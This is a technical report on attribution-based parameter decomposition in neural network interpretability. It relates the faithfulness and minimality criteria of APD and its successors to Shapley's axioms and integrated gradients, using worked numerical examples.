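# Faithfulness and minimality in attribution-based decomposition of neural network parameters

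## Splitting a network's weights, and the axioms of attribution

Parameter decomposition is a family of methods in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what algorithms a neural network has learned. These methods split a trained network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that then stay fixed for every input, into a sum of parameter components. Each component should hold one part of what the network does. The components must add up to the original weights (faithfulness), and the network should need as few of them as possible on any one input (minimality). These requirements closely resemble completeness and the dummy axiom, two conditions that economists and computer scientists place on attribution, the division of credit for a result among the things that contributed to it. Both conditions go back to a 1953 paper on cooperative games.

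### Weights as one long vector

A network usually keeps its weights in matrices. A layer multiplies a list of numbers, its input activations, by a weight matrix and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Writing out the entries of every matrix one after another gives a single vector, often written θ, with one entry for each weight in the network. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) define a parameter component as another vector of the same length, so a component can have non-zero entries in any number of layers. For example, they contend that when a network has stored the fact that the sky is blue, one vector in this space of weights implements that fact, even though neurons scattered over several layers may take part in storing it.

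Within a single matrix, the simplest piece is a matrix of rank one, the outer product $uv^\top$ of two vectors, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $u_i v_j$. Multiplying it by activations $x$ gives $u\,(v\cdot x)$, a multiple of $u$ that depends on how much of the direction $v$ the activations contain. If $x$ is perpendicular to $v$, the output is zero. Every matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces, and a matrix of rank two or more can be written as such a sum in infinitely many ways. The later methods call these pieces subcomponents and build components out of them.

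A matrix of rank $r$ needs at least $r$ such pieces, but a decomposition can use more. This matters because networks appear to represent more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. Braun and colleagues point out that singular value decomposition, the textbook way to split a matrix, cannot separate features in superposition because it yields at most $r$ pieces.

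A 2-by-2 matrix is enough to show what the criteria ask for:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}=\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix}}_{A}+\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}}_{B}$$

Suppose this matrix is the entire network and its inputs are always multiples of (1, 1) or of (1, −1). On the input (1, 1), component A outputs (4, 4) and component B outputs (0, 0). On (1, −1), A outputs (0, 0) and B outputs (2, −2). Ablating a component means removing all or part of it by multiplying it by a number between 0 and 1, called its mask, and then running the network again. On (1, 1), the network's output depends only on A. A mask of one half on A cuts the output to (2, 2), while any mask on B leaves it at (4, 4).

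Braun and colleagues set three criteria for a good decomposition, and A and B meet all of them. Faithfulness holds because A + B = W, and minimality holds because each input needs only one component. Simplicity means that each component uses as little computational machinery as possible, which in practice means low rank and few layers. A and B satisfy this because each has rank one.

Summing to W is not enough to identify the best decomposition. Splitting W into its two columns also gives two rank-one matrices that sum to W, but on (1, 1) they output (3, 1) and (1, 3), so the network needs both. Minimality therefore favours A and B, but only for these inputs. If the data consisted of (1, 0) and (0, 1), the column split would need only one component per input, while A and B would both be needed every time. Minimality depends on the data, normally the training data, so the same matrix can have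 different best decompositions under different data.

Leaving W whole, as a single component, is perfectly faithful and uses one component per input, but it explains nothing. Lee Sharkey, who worked on the method, gives this example in the AXRP podcast interview *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* as the reason for also requiring components to be simple. W is less simple than A and B because it has rank two, while they each have rank one.

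Component B also has entries of −1 in places where W has +1, so components are not subsets of the weights. One component can exceed a weight's value while another offsets the excess. Daniel Filan, who conducted the interview, found this strange. Braun and colleagues concede that it may be counterintuitive, but answer that singular value decomposition does the same and still gives meaningful parts. Allowing such components lets a decomposition find directions that do not line up with individual neurons.

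In a real network, a component can have no effect on the output for a reason that doesn't arise in the 2-by-2 example. Suppose a neuron followed by a ReLU receives −5 from the rest of the network and −1 from some component. The component lowers the total from −5 to −6, but the ReLU outputs zero either way. We therefore can't tell from one matrix and its input whether the network needs a component, because that also depends on everything downstream.

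All three criteria come from the minimum description length principle, under which the best account of some data is the shortest one. A neuron-by-neuron account of a network is perfectly accurate, but it is long, and many neurons take part in several unrelated computations. Braun and colleagues look for the account that is shortest per input. It should use few components on each input, each component should be simple to describe, and all the components together should sum to the network's weights. These criteria can conflict, and training enforces them only approximately, through penalties whose relative strengths the researcher must choose.

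### Why weights and not activations

Most work on decomposing neural networks splits up activations. In sparse dictionary learning, researchers record a layer's activations on many inputs and train a large dictionary of directions, so that a few directions at a time add up to roughly the recorded vector. A transcoder uses similar sparsely active units to predict a layer's output from its input. Researchers have learned a great deal from these tools about what networks represent, but activations are the results of a computation, and splitting them up doesn't explain how the weights produced them. A transcoder imitates the computation, but its function has a different form from the layer it replaces. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, argue that this mismatch makes it hard to edit a network's weights predictably, or to foresee how the network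 will behave on unfamiliar data. Reconstruction errors also remain, and a larger dictionary tends to break one feature into several finer ones (feature splitting), with no obvious point at which to stop.

Braun and colleagues offer a thought experiment on feature splitting in which a layer applies a single linear map to its input. A transcoder can keep lowering its training loss by adding more specialised units, each covering a narrower slice of the data. Parameter components cannot be added freely in this way, because they must still sum to the weights. The argument is plausible for an exact sum and an ideal optimum, but whether trained decompositions behave this way needs to be tested experimentally.

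Faithfulness in this sense is stricter than the faithfulness that interpretability researchers usually have in mind. Wang and colleagues, in a 2022 study of how the language model GPT-2 small completes a certain kind of sentence, looked for a circuit, a subset of the model's parts that suffices for one behaviour. For them a circuit was faithful if it performed the task about as well as the whole model. That is behavioural faithfulness. Parameter faithfulness concerns the weights themselves, and Braun and colleagues separate the two with care. If the components sum exactly to the original weights, then running all of them together must reproduce the original behaviour, since it is the same network. The reverse fails. Take a network with one input and one hidden neuron that computes

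$$f(x)=w_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1x).$$

The weights $w_1=1,\ w_2=1$ and the weights $w_1=2,\ w_2=\tfrac12$ give the same output on every input, because doubling the argument of a ReLU doubles its result, which $w_2=\tfrac12$ then halves. Components that sum to $(2, \tfrac12)$ therefore match the first network's behaviour perfectly but are unfaithful to its weights. Parameter faithfulness guarantees only the behaviour of the full sum, so minimality has to cover what a few components do on one input.

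### Three methods in succession

Braun and colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) in January 2025. It scores each component's contribution to an output and keeps the highest-scoring components. In June 2025, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) replaced it with stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD). They gave three reasons for the change. Each APD component takes as much memory as the entire network, APD found the right components only within a narrow range of settings, and attribution scores are often poor estimates of the effect of removing a component. SPD uses rank-one subcomponents and tests them by ablating them by random amounts.

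Its successor, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), adds ablations chosen to do as much damage as possible. Goodfire published it online on 5 May 2026, and a preprint followed in October. VPD also adopts as a separate criterion that every set of components containing the needed ones should reproduce the output. Its developers call this mechanistic faithfulness. The APD paper had included the same condition in its formal definition of an unused component. VPD was applied to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, whereas APD had been applied only to toy networks.

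Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey worked on all three methods. The methods' developers produced nearly all the experimental evidence and chose the test networks and most of the measures. This evidence warrants the same caution as any developer's results that outsiders have not yet repeated.

### Shapley's axioms

The theory of attribution began in game theory with "A value for n-person games" (1953), in which Lloyd Shapley asked what each player in a cooperative game can expect to receive. Such a game assigns every coalition $S$ of players a number $v(S)$, the amount that those players can obtain together, with $v(\emptyset)=0$. A value is a rule that assigns a payment $\phi_i(v)$ to each player $i$.

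The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value* gives Shapley's three axioms, including symmetry and linearity. Symmetry means that a player's payment does not depend on its label. If $\pi$ relabels the players and turns the game $v$ into $v'$, then $\phi_{\pi i}(v')=\phi_i(v)$, so two players with interchangeable roles receive the same amount. Linearity means that payments add when games add, so $\phi_i(v+u)=\phi_i(v)+\phi_i(u)$.

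The remaining axiom, which lecture notes from the Indian Institute of Science call the carrier axiom, takes more unpacking. A set $T$ of players is a carrier if nobody outside it ever makes a difference, so that $v(S\cap T)=v(S)$ for every coalition $S$. The axiom requires the members of any carrier to share exactly what the carrier earns:

$$\sum_{i\in T}\phi_i(v)=v(T).$$

Two conditions follow. The set $N$ of all players is always a carrier, so the payments sum to $v(N)$, a condition called efficiency. Now suppose that $j$ is a null player, meaning that $v(S\cup\{j\})=v(S)$ for every coalition $S$. Then the players other than $j$ also form a carrier, and their payments also sum to $v(N)$, so $\phi_j(v)=0$. Shapley included both conditions in a single requirement, but later writers usually list them separately. *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989), for example, lists efficiency,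 symmetry, the null player axiom and additivity.

Only one rule satisfies the axioms. With $|S|$ for the number of players in $S$ and $n$ for the number in the game, it is

$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{(|S|-1)!\,(n-|S|)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S)-v(S\setminus\{i\})\bigr].$$

The bracket is what player $i$ adds to the coalition $S$, and the fraction is the share of arrival orders in which $i$ joins just after the rest of $S$. A player's Shapley value is therefore the average amount the player adds on arrival, over all possible orders.

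Take two players with $v(\{1\})=4$, $v(\{2\})=2$ and $v(\{1,2\})=10$. If player 1 arrives first, player 1 adds 4 and player 2 adds 6. If player 2 arrives first, player 2 adds 2 and player 1 adds 8. The averages are

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(4+8)=6,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(6+2)=4,$$

and they add up to 10, as efficiency requires. Working together earns the pair 4 more than they would earn apart, and the rule gives half of that surplus to each.

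Small changes to this game illustrate two meanings of "dummy". If we lower $v(\{1,2\})$ to 6, player 2 adds exactly 2 whoever else is present. Many game theorists call such a player a dummy, and the Shapley value assigns it 2, the same value it has alone. If we then lower $v(\{2\})$ to 0 and $v(\{1,2\})$ to 4, player 2 adds nothing to any coalition and is called a null player, whose Shapley value is zero. Machine-learning papers that invoke the "dummy axiom" nearly always mean the null player, and this report uses "dummy" in that sense from here on.

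### From players to inputs

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) brought this approach to neural networks in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. Given a network $F$, an input $x$ and a baseline input $x'$ that represents the absence of information, such as a black image, an attribution is a list of numbers $a_1,\dots,a_n$, where $a_i$ is the contribution of input feature $i$ (a pixel, for example) to the output. They turned to axioms because every experimental test they could think of was ambiguous. If altering the pixels with the highest attributions barely changes the output, the attribution may be wrong, the network may be misbehaving, or the altered image may be unlike anything in the training data.

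Completeness is efficiency under another name, as *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) notes:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i=F(x)-F(x').$$

The attributions account for the entire change in output between baseline and input, which gives the size and sign of each score a meaning. The dummy axiom, which Sundararajan and colleagues call Sensitivity(b), covers features that the function ignores:

$$F(x)\ \text{does not depend on}\ x_i\ \Longrightarrow\ a_i=0.$$

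The condition covers the function as a whole. A feature that happens to make no difference at one particular input does not meet it.

Symmetry applies to two features that one can swap without changing the function. If $F(\dots,x_i,\dots,x_j,\dots)=F(\dots,x_j,\dots,x_i,\dots)$ for all inputs, and if $x_i=x_j$ and $x'_i=x'_j$, then $a_i=a_j$. Implementation invariance has no counterpart among Shapley's axioms, because a game comes without any inner workings. For two networks $F$ and $G$ with attributions $a^F$ and $a^G$,

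$$F(x)=G(x)\ \text{for all}\ x\ \Longrightarrow\ a^F_i=a^G_i\ \text{for all}\ i.$$

An obvious way to score a feature is to multiply its value by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as the feature changes. The result can violate completeness badly. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output rises by 1, so completeness requires a score of 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so the score is 0. APD also scores its components with gradients, so this failure is somewhat relevant to it.

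Their remedy, integrated gradients, collects the gradient along the whole straight line from baseline to input:

$$a_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the rise in output. Completeness holds for any function that is smooth enough, including ReLU networks, by the fundamental theorem of calculus.

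More than one method satisfies the axioms. Sundararajan and colleagues cite a theorem by Friedman that the only methods that always satisfy completeness, dummy, linearity and implementation invariance are those based on integrating along some path from baseline to input. They then prove that, among single paths, only the straight line preserves symmetry. If averages over several paths are also allowed, Shapley's rule qualifies too, and it can give different scores from integrated gradients. For $F=\min(x_1,x_2)$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), the first feature is the smaller one all along the straight line, so integrated gradients gives it a score of 1 and the second feature 0. Shapley's rule averages over the two orders in which the features can change. In each order, the first change has no effect and the second raises the output by 1, so each feature receives ½. Sundararajan and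 colleagues call the preference for either answer somewhat subjective. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cautions that uniqueness results of this kind fix the class of methods in advance. The example also shows that, although the dummy axiom gives zero to any feature the function doesn't depend on, a feature can score zero under integrated gradients even when the function does depend on it.

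Implementation invariance is hard to apply to parameter decomposition. The one-neuron networks with weights (1, 1) and (2, ½) compute the same function, so under the axiom their input must receive identical scores. But their components must differ, because one set has to sum to (1, 1) and the other to (2, ½). A method for describing the implementation has to depend on it, so this is not a defect in itself. Braun and colleagues would still like a decomposition to ignore weight changes that leave the underlying algorithm unchanged. However, APD measures simplicity by the rank of each weight matrix, so the same computation may count as more complex when the network spreads it over two layers. Completeness and dummy don't raise this difficulty at the outset, because each refers only to some units and an output, and the units need not be input features.

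## How attribution-based decomposition enforces its criteria

APD finds its components by gradient descent, the procedure used to train neural networks. The network under study, called the target network, has a weight vector $\theta^*$ that stays fixed. APD starts from $C$ random vectors of the same length as $\theta^*$, $P_1,\dots,P_C$, and adjusts them step by step to lower three penalties, one for each criterion. Braun and colleagues leave the biases, constants that a layer adds after multiplying by its weights, out of the decomposition and treat them as one extra component that is always on.

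### One training step

The faithfulness penalty is the squared difference between the weights and the sum of the components, added up over every weight $i$ in the network:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{faithfulness}}=\sum_i\Bigl(\theta^*_i-\sum_{c=1}^{C}P_{c,i}\Bigr)^2.$$

It does not depend on the input, and it reaches zero only when the components sum exactly to the original weights.

The other penalties apply to the components that the network uses on a given input, so APD first has to estimate which ones those are. An exact answer would require running the network with every combination of components removed. With 130 components, the number that Braun and colleagues used on one toy network, that means about $10^{39}$ runs, even without partial removals. APD instead runs the target network once on the input $x$ and computes the gradient of every output with respect to every weight. The attribution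 of component $c$ is then

$$A_c(x)=\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_{o=1}^{d}\Bigl(\sum_i\frac{\partial f_o(x,\theta^*)}{\partial\theta_i}\,P_{c,i}\Bigr)^2},$$

where $f_o$ is output number $o$ and $d$ is the number of outputs.

The inner sum multiplies each entry of the component by the rate at which output $o$ changes with the corresponding weight. It estimates how much output $o$ would change if we removed the component, assuming that these rates stay constant as we remove it. The rest of the formula combines the estimates for all outputs into a single score by taking their root mean square. Squaring discards the sign, so a component that lowers an output scores as high as one that raises it by the same amount.

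In a network with a single matrix, the rate really is constant, and the inner sum equals the component's own output. For the earlier 2-by-2 matrix $W=A+B$, A outputs (4, 4) on the input (1, 1), so its attribution is $\sqrt{(16+16)/2}=4$, while B's is 0. On the input (1, −1), A's attribution is 0 and B's is 2.

APD next keeps the components with the highest attributions across a batch of inputs and drops the others, a procedure known as batch top-k. The researcher sets $k$, the average number of components to keep per input. Because APD selects across the batch, some inputs can have more than $k$ components and others fewer. In one toy network with five input features, each present 5% of the time, $k$ was 0.211 and a batch held 2,048 inputs. APD therefore kept 432 components per batch, and most inputs got none.

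The network then runs a second time, with the sum of the selected components as its only weights. Writing $s_c(x)=1$ for a selected component and 0 for any other, the minimality penalty is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{minimality}}(x)=D\bigl(f(x,\theta^*),\,f(x,\kappa(x))\bigr),\qquad \kappa(x)=\sum_{c=1}^{C}s_c(x)\,P_c,$$

where $D$ measures the distance between two outputs, for instance by their mean squared difference. In the 2-by-2 example with one component per input, A alone reproduces the output (4, 4) and the penalty is zero. If we split $W$ into its two columns instead, both columns score $\sqrt5$ on (1, 1). Whichever one APD keeps, the output is (3, 1) or (1, 3), and the penalty is 5.

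A second backward pass adjusts the selected components so that they reproduce the output better. Sharkey told Filan that this should also raise their attributions on that input. This penalty does not correct the components that were not selected, even if the network needed them. Filan suggested also training those components to matter less, which Sharkey did not recall trying. Braun and colleagues tried penalising every component's attribution directly, without selecting any, but their early attempts worked less well for reasons they could not identify.

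Filan also doubted that this procedure would make different inputs share components. Suppose the network does the same thing on two inputs, but APD selects components 1, 3 and 5 on one and 2, 4 and 6 on the other. Each input still uses three components, so sharing them would not lower the count. Sharkey replied that two components doing the same job will rarely score equally. APD selects and trains the one with the slightly higher score more often, until it takes over the job. Filan pointed out that this explanation assumes a true decomposition for training to converge on, and Sharkey said he was undecided about whether one exists.

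If $k$ is too high, APD splits one computation across extra components, and if it is too low, APD combines two computations in one component. Braun and colleagues could search for a suitable value because they already knew the right components of their toy networks, but nobody knows the right components of a language model. In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues blame a badly chosen $k$ for one APD decomposition that they now consider wrong.

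The selected components could match the network's output perfectly but compute it differently. In some experiments, Braun and colleagues therefore also penalised differences in the activations inside the network. They did not want an exact match everywhere, because theories of computation in superposition predict that unused components add noise to a neuron's input, which the nonlinearity then filters out. A good set of selected components should lack that noise. They leave open how closely the internal activations should match.

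The simplicity penalty stands in for rank. Rank jumps between whole numbers, so gradient descent cannot lower it gradually. APD uses the singular values of each matrix, the factors by which the matrix stretches its input along certain perpendicular directions. The number of non-zero singular values is the rank. Writing $\lambda_{c,l,m}$ for singular value $m$ of component $c$ in layer $l$, the penalty is

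$$\mathcal L_{\text{simplicity}}(x)=\sum_{c\,:\,s_c(x)=1}\ \sum_{l}\sum_{m}\lambda_{c,l,m}^{\,p},$$

the $p$-th power of what mathematicians call the Schatten norm. The smaller $p$ is, the closer each non-zero term comes to 1 and the closer the sum comes to the rank. Braun and colleagues used $p=1$ or $p=0.9$. To avoid computing singular values at every step, they store each matrix as a sum of outer products $uv^\top$ and use the length of $u$ times the length of $v$ in place of each singular value.

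With $p=1$, leaving the matrix $W$ whole gives a penalty of 6 on every input, because its singular values are 4 and 2. The penalty is 4 for A and 2 for B, and only one of them is active at a time, so the average penalty is 3 if both kinds of input are equally common. Unlike rank, this penalty also falls when a component gets smaller. Braun and colleagues suspect that this is part of why APD's components come out slightly too small.

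The full loss adds the three penalties:

$$\mathcal L=\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{simplicity}}+\beta\,\mathcal L_{\text{minimality}}+\mathcal L_{\text{faithfulness}}.$$

The researcher chooses α and β. In Braun and colleagues' experiments, α ranged from 0.7 to 10 times β. They report that these coefficients significantly affected the outcome, while learning rate, batch size and $p$ mattered much less.

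### Where minimality and simplicity come from

Braun and colleagues derive two of the three penalties by counting the bits needed to describe which components the network uses on an input. Suppose first that every component has rank one, and that recording one attribution takes α bits. Recording all of them takes $C\alpha$ bits, or 8,192 bits for 1,024 components at 8 bits each. If only five attributions are non-zero, listing just those five takes 90 bits, because each entry needs $\log_2 C=10$ bits to identify the component and 8 bits for its attribution. The description is shorter when fewer components are active, so penalizing its length encourages minimality.

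A component of higher rank can count as several rank-one pieces that share one label. Two pieces that always act together cost $2\log_2C+2\alpha$ bits if we list them separately, but only $\log_2C+2\alpha$ if we list them as one component. The general formula is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{MDL}}(x)=\log_2 C\underbrace{\sum_{c}\|A_c(x)\|_0}_{\text{minimality}}+\alpha\underbrace{\sum_{c}\|A_c(x)\|_0\sum_l\operatorname{rank}(P_{c,l})}_{\text{simplicity}},$$

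where $\|A_c(x)\|_0$ is 1 if the attribution is non-zero and 0 otherwise, and $P_{c,l}$ is the part of component $c$ in layer $l$. The first sum counts the active components and the second adds up their ranks. Neither refers to the target network's weights, so Braun and colleagues add the faithfulness penalty separately. They also replace $\log_2C$ with the adjustable coefficient β. Top-k selection and the Schatten norm then take the place of the two counts, which gradient descent cannot handle.

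The coefficient α controls how finely the method divides the network. Suppose that two rank-one pieces act together on a fraction $q$ of inputs, and that exactly one of them acts on a fraction $r$. If we hold $C$ fixed, keeping them apart costs $(2q+r)(\log_2C+\alpha)$ bits per input on average and merging them costs $(q+r)(\log_2C+2\alpha)$. Merging is therefore cheaper when

$$\alpha r<q\log_2C.$$

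With 1,024 components and α = 8, merging two pieces is worthwhile unless one is active without the other more than 1.25 times as often as both are active together. With α = 100, this threshold falls to 0.1 times.

At α = 0, extra rank adds nothing to the description length, so merging components never increases it. Braun and colleagues conclude that all components would merge into one, returning the original network. As α grows without limit, they expect every component to become rank one. By the inequality above, merging two pieces that always act together still saves $\log_2C$ bits at any finite α, but this saving becomes negligible relative to the rest of the description length.

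Filan asked whether APD, if applied to a car, would treat the steering wheel and the speedometer as one component, since both operate whenever the car is running. Sharkey answered that it depends on what we want the car to do and which situations we examine. If a driver's behaviour never depends on the speedometer, we can remove it without changing the journey. He agreed that APD can separate two mechanisms only if the data include cases that distinguish them.

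The derivation's term for rank is a weak point. An early reader of the paper objected that a component has only one attribution, whatever its rank, so recording it should take α bits rather than α bits per unit of rank. One of the method's developers replied that the idea was to record each rank-one piece's attribution separately. Computing a component's attribution involves summing contributions from these pieces, but the developer conceded that APD never needs to store them and found this part of the mathematics somewhat unsatisfying. It is unclear why someone who only needs to know which components to switch on would want a separate number for each piece.

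The objection seems right. With α bits per component, the description length depends only on how many components are active, so leaving the network whole would always give one of the shortest descriptions. Simplicity would then need its own justification. The same reader thought it natural enough to add a rank penalty separately, though this would make the theory somewhat less unified.

Rank can also miss complexity altogether. Suppose that two mechanisms write to the same direction $u$ but read from different directions $v_1$ and $v_2$. Their sum is

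$$uv_1^\top+uv_2^\top=u(v_1+v_2)^\top,$$

which still has rank one. If the two mechanisms never act on the same input, merging them changes neither the number of active components nor their total rank. In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues describe a theoretical network in which 64 separate rank-one circuits could collapse into eight rank-one matrices in this way. They also saw signs of it in trained decompositions, where some subcomponents seemed to take part in two unrelated computations.

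Filan asked whether description length could at least determine how many components to use, since statisticians use it for similar choices. Sharkey thought it could improve on the current method but doubted it would identify a single best decomposition. Researchers would still have to decide how much reconstruction error and complexity to accept.

### When a component counts as inactive

The minimality penalty compares the full network with only one alternative, in which all the unselected components are removed together. Braun and colleagues argue that passing this test is not enough to show that those components play no part in the computation. For example, suppose a network $f(x)=5x$ has its single weight split into three components, 5, 3 and −3. Removing the last two together leaves the output unchanged because they cancel, so they look inactive. But each affects the output, and removing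 only the 3 changes it from $5x$ to $2x$.

Their stricter definition asks for the same output along every path from the full network to the reduced one. Each component $c$ gets a mask $\gamma_c(x,t)$ that starts at 1 when $t=0$ and moves steadily, without reversing, to $s_c(x)$ when $t=1$. Every such choice of paths must satisfy

$$f\Bigl(x,\ \sum_{c=1}^{C}\gamma_c(x,t)\,P_c\Bigr)\approx f(x,\theta^*)\qquad\text{for all }t\in[0,1].$$

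An active component has $s_c(x)=1$, so its mask stays at 1. The masks of inactive components fall to 0, and each can fall at its own speed. If the masks on 3 and −3 fall together, the output stays at $5x$. If one falls first, the output changes, so the definition counts both components as active. Because the speeds can differ, the paths together cover every combination of masks between 0 and 1 on the inactive components, so the definition requires that removing these components wholly or partly, in any combination, leaves the output unchanged. This also excludes decompositions whose components imitate the network's behaviour but are unrelated to its weights, except for one component that makes up the difference in the sum.

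Any vector can be split into a sum of other vectors, so faithfulness alone assumes nothing about a network. Combined with the definition above, it becomes a substantial claim, which Braun and colleagues call the assumption of parameter linearity. Under this assumption, a network's mechanisms add up to its weights, and on each input we can remove any combination of the unused ones. They report that it held approximately in all the toy networks they studied, and in one of these they checked it by removing random halves of the components. Some theoretical constructions of computation in superposition also satisfy it, up to a little noise. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that whether it holds for the networks people want to understand is an empirical question.

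Some networks may satisfy the assumption without yielding a useful decomposition. Sharkey told Filan that in networks trained on modular addition or on multiplication tables for mathematical groups, every mechanism might be active on every input. APD would then return the original network as a single component. He was willing to accept that result because there would be nothing to separate.

APD doesn't train on the strict definition because there are far too many mask combinations. It relies on attributions to find components that would meet the definition, and its second run tests only the case where all the unselected components are fully removed at once. In the one-weight network, the components 5, 3 and −3 have attributions of $5|x|$, $3|x|$ and $3|x|$, so the cancelling pair does receive attribution. But when APD selects one component per input, it selects the 5, reproduces the output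 perfectly and gets a minimality penalty of zero. The strict definition is therefore a standard for judging APD's components, but training doesn't guarantee that they meet it.

### The ideal components of a small network

A toy model of superposition, which Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022, is small enough for us to see what APD should find. The network compresses a list of input features into fewer dimensions and then tries to recover the original list:

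$$\hat x=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top Wx+b).$$

In the smallest version, $W$ has two rows and five columns, so the network must store five features in two dimensions. It can do this because few features are present at once. Each column of $W$ is the direction in which the network stores one feature, and after training the five columns often point to the corners of a regular pentagon.

The ideal components are the matrices $Z^{(1)},\dots,Z^{(5)}$, where $Z^{(c)}$ keeps column $c$ of $W$ and has zeros everywhere else. They sum to $W$, and each has rank one. To see that one of them is enough when only one feature is present, suppose that the columns have length 1 and that every bias is −0.31. If only the first feature is present, with value 1, then before the biases and the ReLU the full network computes

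$$W^\top Wx\approx(1,\ 0.309,\ -0.809,\ -0.809,\ 0.309).$$

The last four numbers are interference from the other features' directions. Adding the bias makes the first number 0.69 and all the others negative, so the output is (0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0). Using $Z^{(1)}$ in place of $W$ removes the interference before the ReLU and gives the same output.

The gradients correctly rank $Z^{(1)}$ first here, but they overestimate its effect. The other four components have an attribution of zero because small changes to them affect only outputs that the ReLU has set to zero. The gradient-based estimate is that removing $Z^{(1)}$ would lower the first output by 2, because the column appears twice in the formula, once in $W$ and once in $W^\top$. The actual drop is 0.69, but APD needs only the ranking to be correct.

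APD was very sensitive to its settings in this two-dimensional version, which Braun and colleagues attribute to the large amount of interference. They got good results only by taking the gradients from the sum of the components instead of from the target network, a change that did not help in their other experiments. A version with 40 features in ten dimensions was easier, although Sharkey still described finding the right settings as "pretty hard".

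### Where gradients mislead

Braun and colleagues acknowledge that gradient attributions are only a first-order approximation to the effect of removing a component. The estimate can be badly wrong if the output's rate of change varies as the component shrinks.

The main example given of a misleadingly low attribution is a saturated softmax. Attention layers in language models use the softmax function to turn a list of scores into positive weights that sum to one, which set how much information the layer takes from each position in the text. When one score is far above the others, its weight is almost exactly one, and small changes to the scores hardly affect it, so the gradient is close to zero. Removing the component responsible for the high score might make the layer take its information from entirely different positions, but the component would get a low attribution on the inputs where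 the network relies on it most.

Such a mistake also affects what APD learns. If the second run omits a component that the network needs, training changes the selected components to compensate. They may then take over part of a computation that belongs in another component.

It is hard to tell how often this happened in the experiments. Sharkey partly blamed gradient attributions for the team's difficulties with one network whose weights were set by hand. However, the team had tried scoring components by removing them one at a time, mostly on that network, and noticed little difference. None of the toy networks in the paper had an attention layer, so the experiments could not show how much harm a saturated softmax does.

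Braun and colleagues proposed two possible remedies, using integrated gradients instead of the plain gradient or learning a mask for each component on each input during training. In SPD, Bushnaq and colleagues dropped attributions and learned such masks instead.

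## How later methods replaced attribution with removal tests

An attribution estimates the effect of removing a component. SPD tests this effect by ablating many components by random amounts and running the network again. VPD also searches for the ablations that do the most damage. Since neither method ranks components by attribution, both train a second network to predict which components are needed for a given input.

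### What APD's design cost

An APD component has one entry for every weight in the network, even if the mechanism it should capture lies in a single matrix. VPD later split 24 of a language model's matrices, which together hold about 28 million weights, into an initial 38,912 pieces. Stored as full-length vectors, those pieces would take about 1.1 trillion numbers. VPD instead stores each piece as the two vectors of an outer product, which takes 121 million numbers in all, roughly four times the number of weights.

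Top-k selection required researchers to guess $k$ and made training unstable. A tiny change in one attribution can move a component into or out of the selected set, which makes the loss jump, and gradient descent works poorly on a loss with jumps. APD's simplicity penalty also conflicted with its faithfulness penalty, because it shrank components that had to add up to the full weights. Other components then had to supply what was missing.

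Bushnaq and colleagues worry most about attribution errors that always go in the same direction. If gradients underestimate a component's importance on every input of a certain kind, APD trains the wrong components on all of them, and more data does not correct the mistake. The SPD paper predicts that testing removals directly will give much better estimates than even fairly sophisticated attribution methods such as integrated gradients, but it does not run that comparison. SPD changed all of these features at once, so its better results on small networks don't show which change mattered most.

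Another option is to keep the gradients and give up faithfulness. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) did this in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, nearly three months before SPD appeared. Their method measures the distance between a network's output on one input and its output on another, randomly chosen input, then takes the gradient of this distance with respect to the weights. It learns a set of low-rank directions such that, for any pair of inputs, a few of them are enough to reconstruct the gradient.

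Chrisman and colleagues use a training loss that measures only how well the directions reconstruct the gradients, and they rescale every direction to length one after each update. The directions don't have to sum to the original weights, and a direction and its negative are interchangeable. The method therefore finds changes to the weights that would move particular outputs, whereas APD and its successors are designed to find the parts that make up the weights.

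### Subcomponents and causal importance

SPD splits each weight matrix $W^l$ separately into $C$ subcomponents:

$$W^l\approx\sum_{c=1}^{C}u^l_c\,(v^l_c)^\top.$$

The number of subcomponents, $C$, can be larger than the rank of the matrix. For the toy network that stores five features in two dimensions, Bushnaq and colleagues used 20 subcomponents for a matrix of rank two. SPD uses APD's faithfulness penalty, divided by the number of weights.

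SPD needs no simplicity penalty because every subcomponent has rank one and lies in a single matrix. However, it splits any mechanism that has a higher rank or spans several layers into pieces that someone must group afterwards. In the toy networks, the researchers already knew the groups.

The causal importance $g_c(x)$ of a subcomponent is a number between 0 and 1 that limits how far SPD may ablate it on the input $x$. SPD draws a random number $r_c$ between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and sets the mask to

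$$m_c=g_c(x)+\bigl(1-g_c(x)\bigr)\,r_c.$$

| Causal importance | Possible masks | Average mask | Most that SPD can remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | all of it |
| 0.4 | 0.4 to 1 | 0.7 | 60% |
| 1 | only 1 | 1 | nothing |

The importance is a lower limit on the mask. A set of importances is correct if the network's output stays approximately the same for every choice of $r_c$. This criterion extends the APD paper's strict definition of an inactive component to subcomponents that we can remove only in part.

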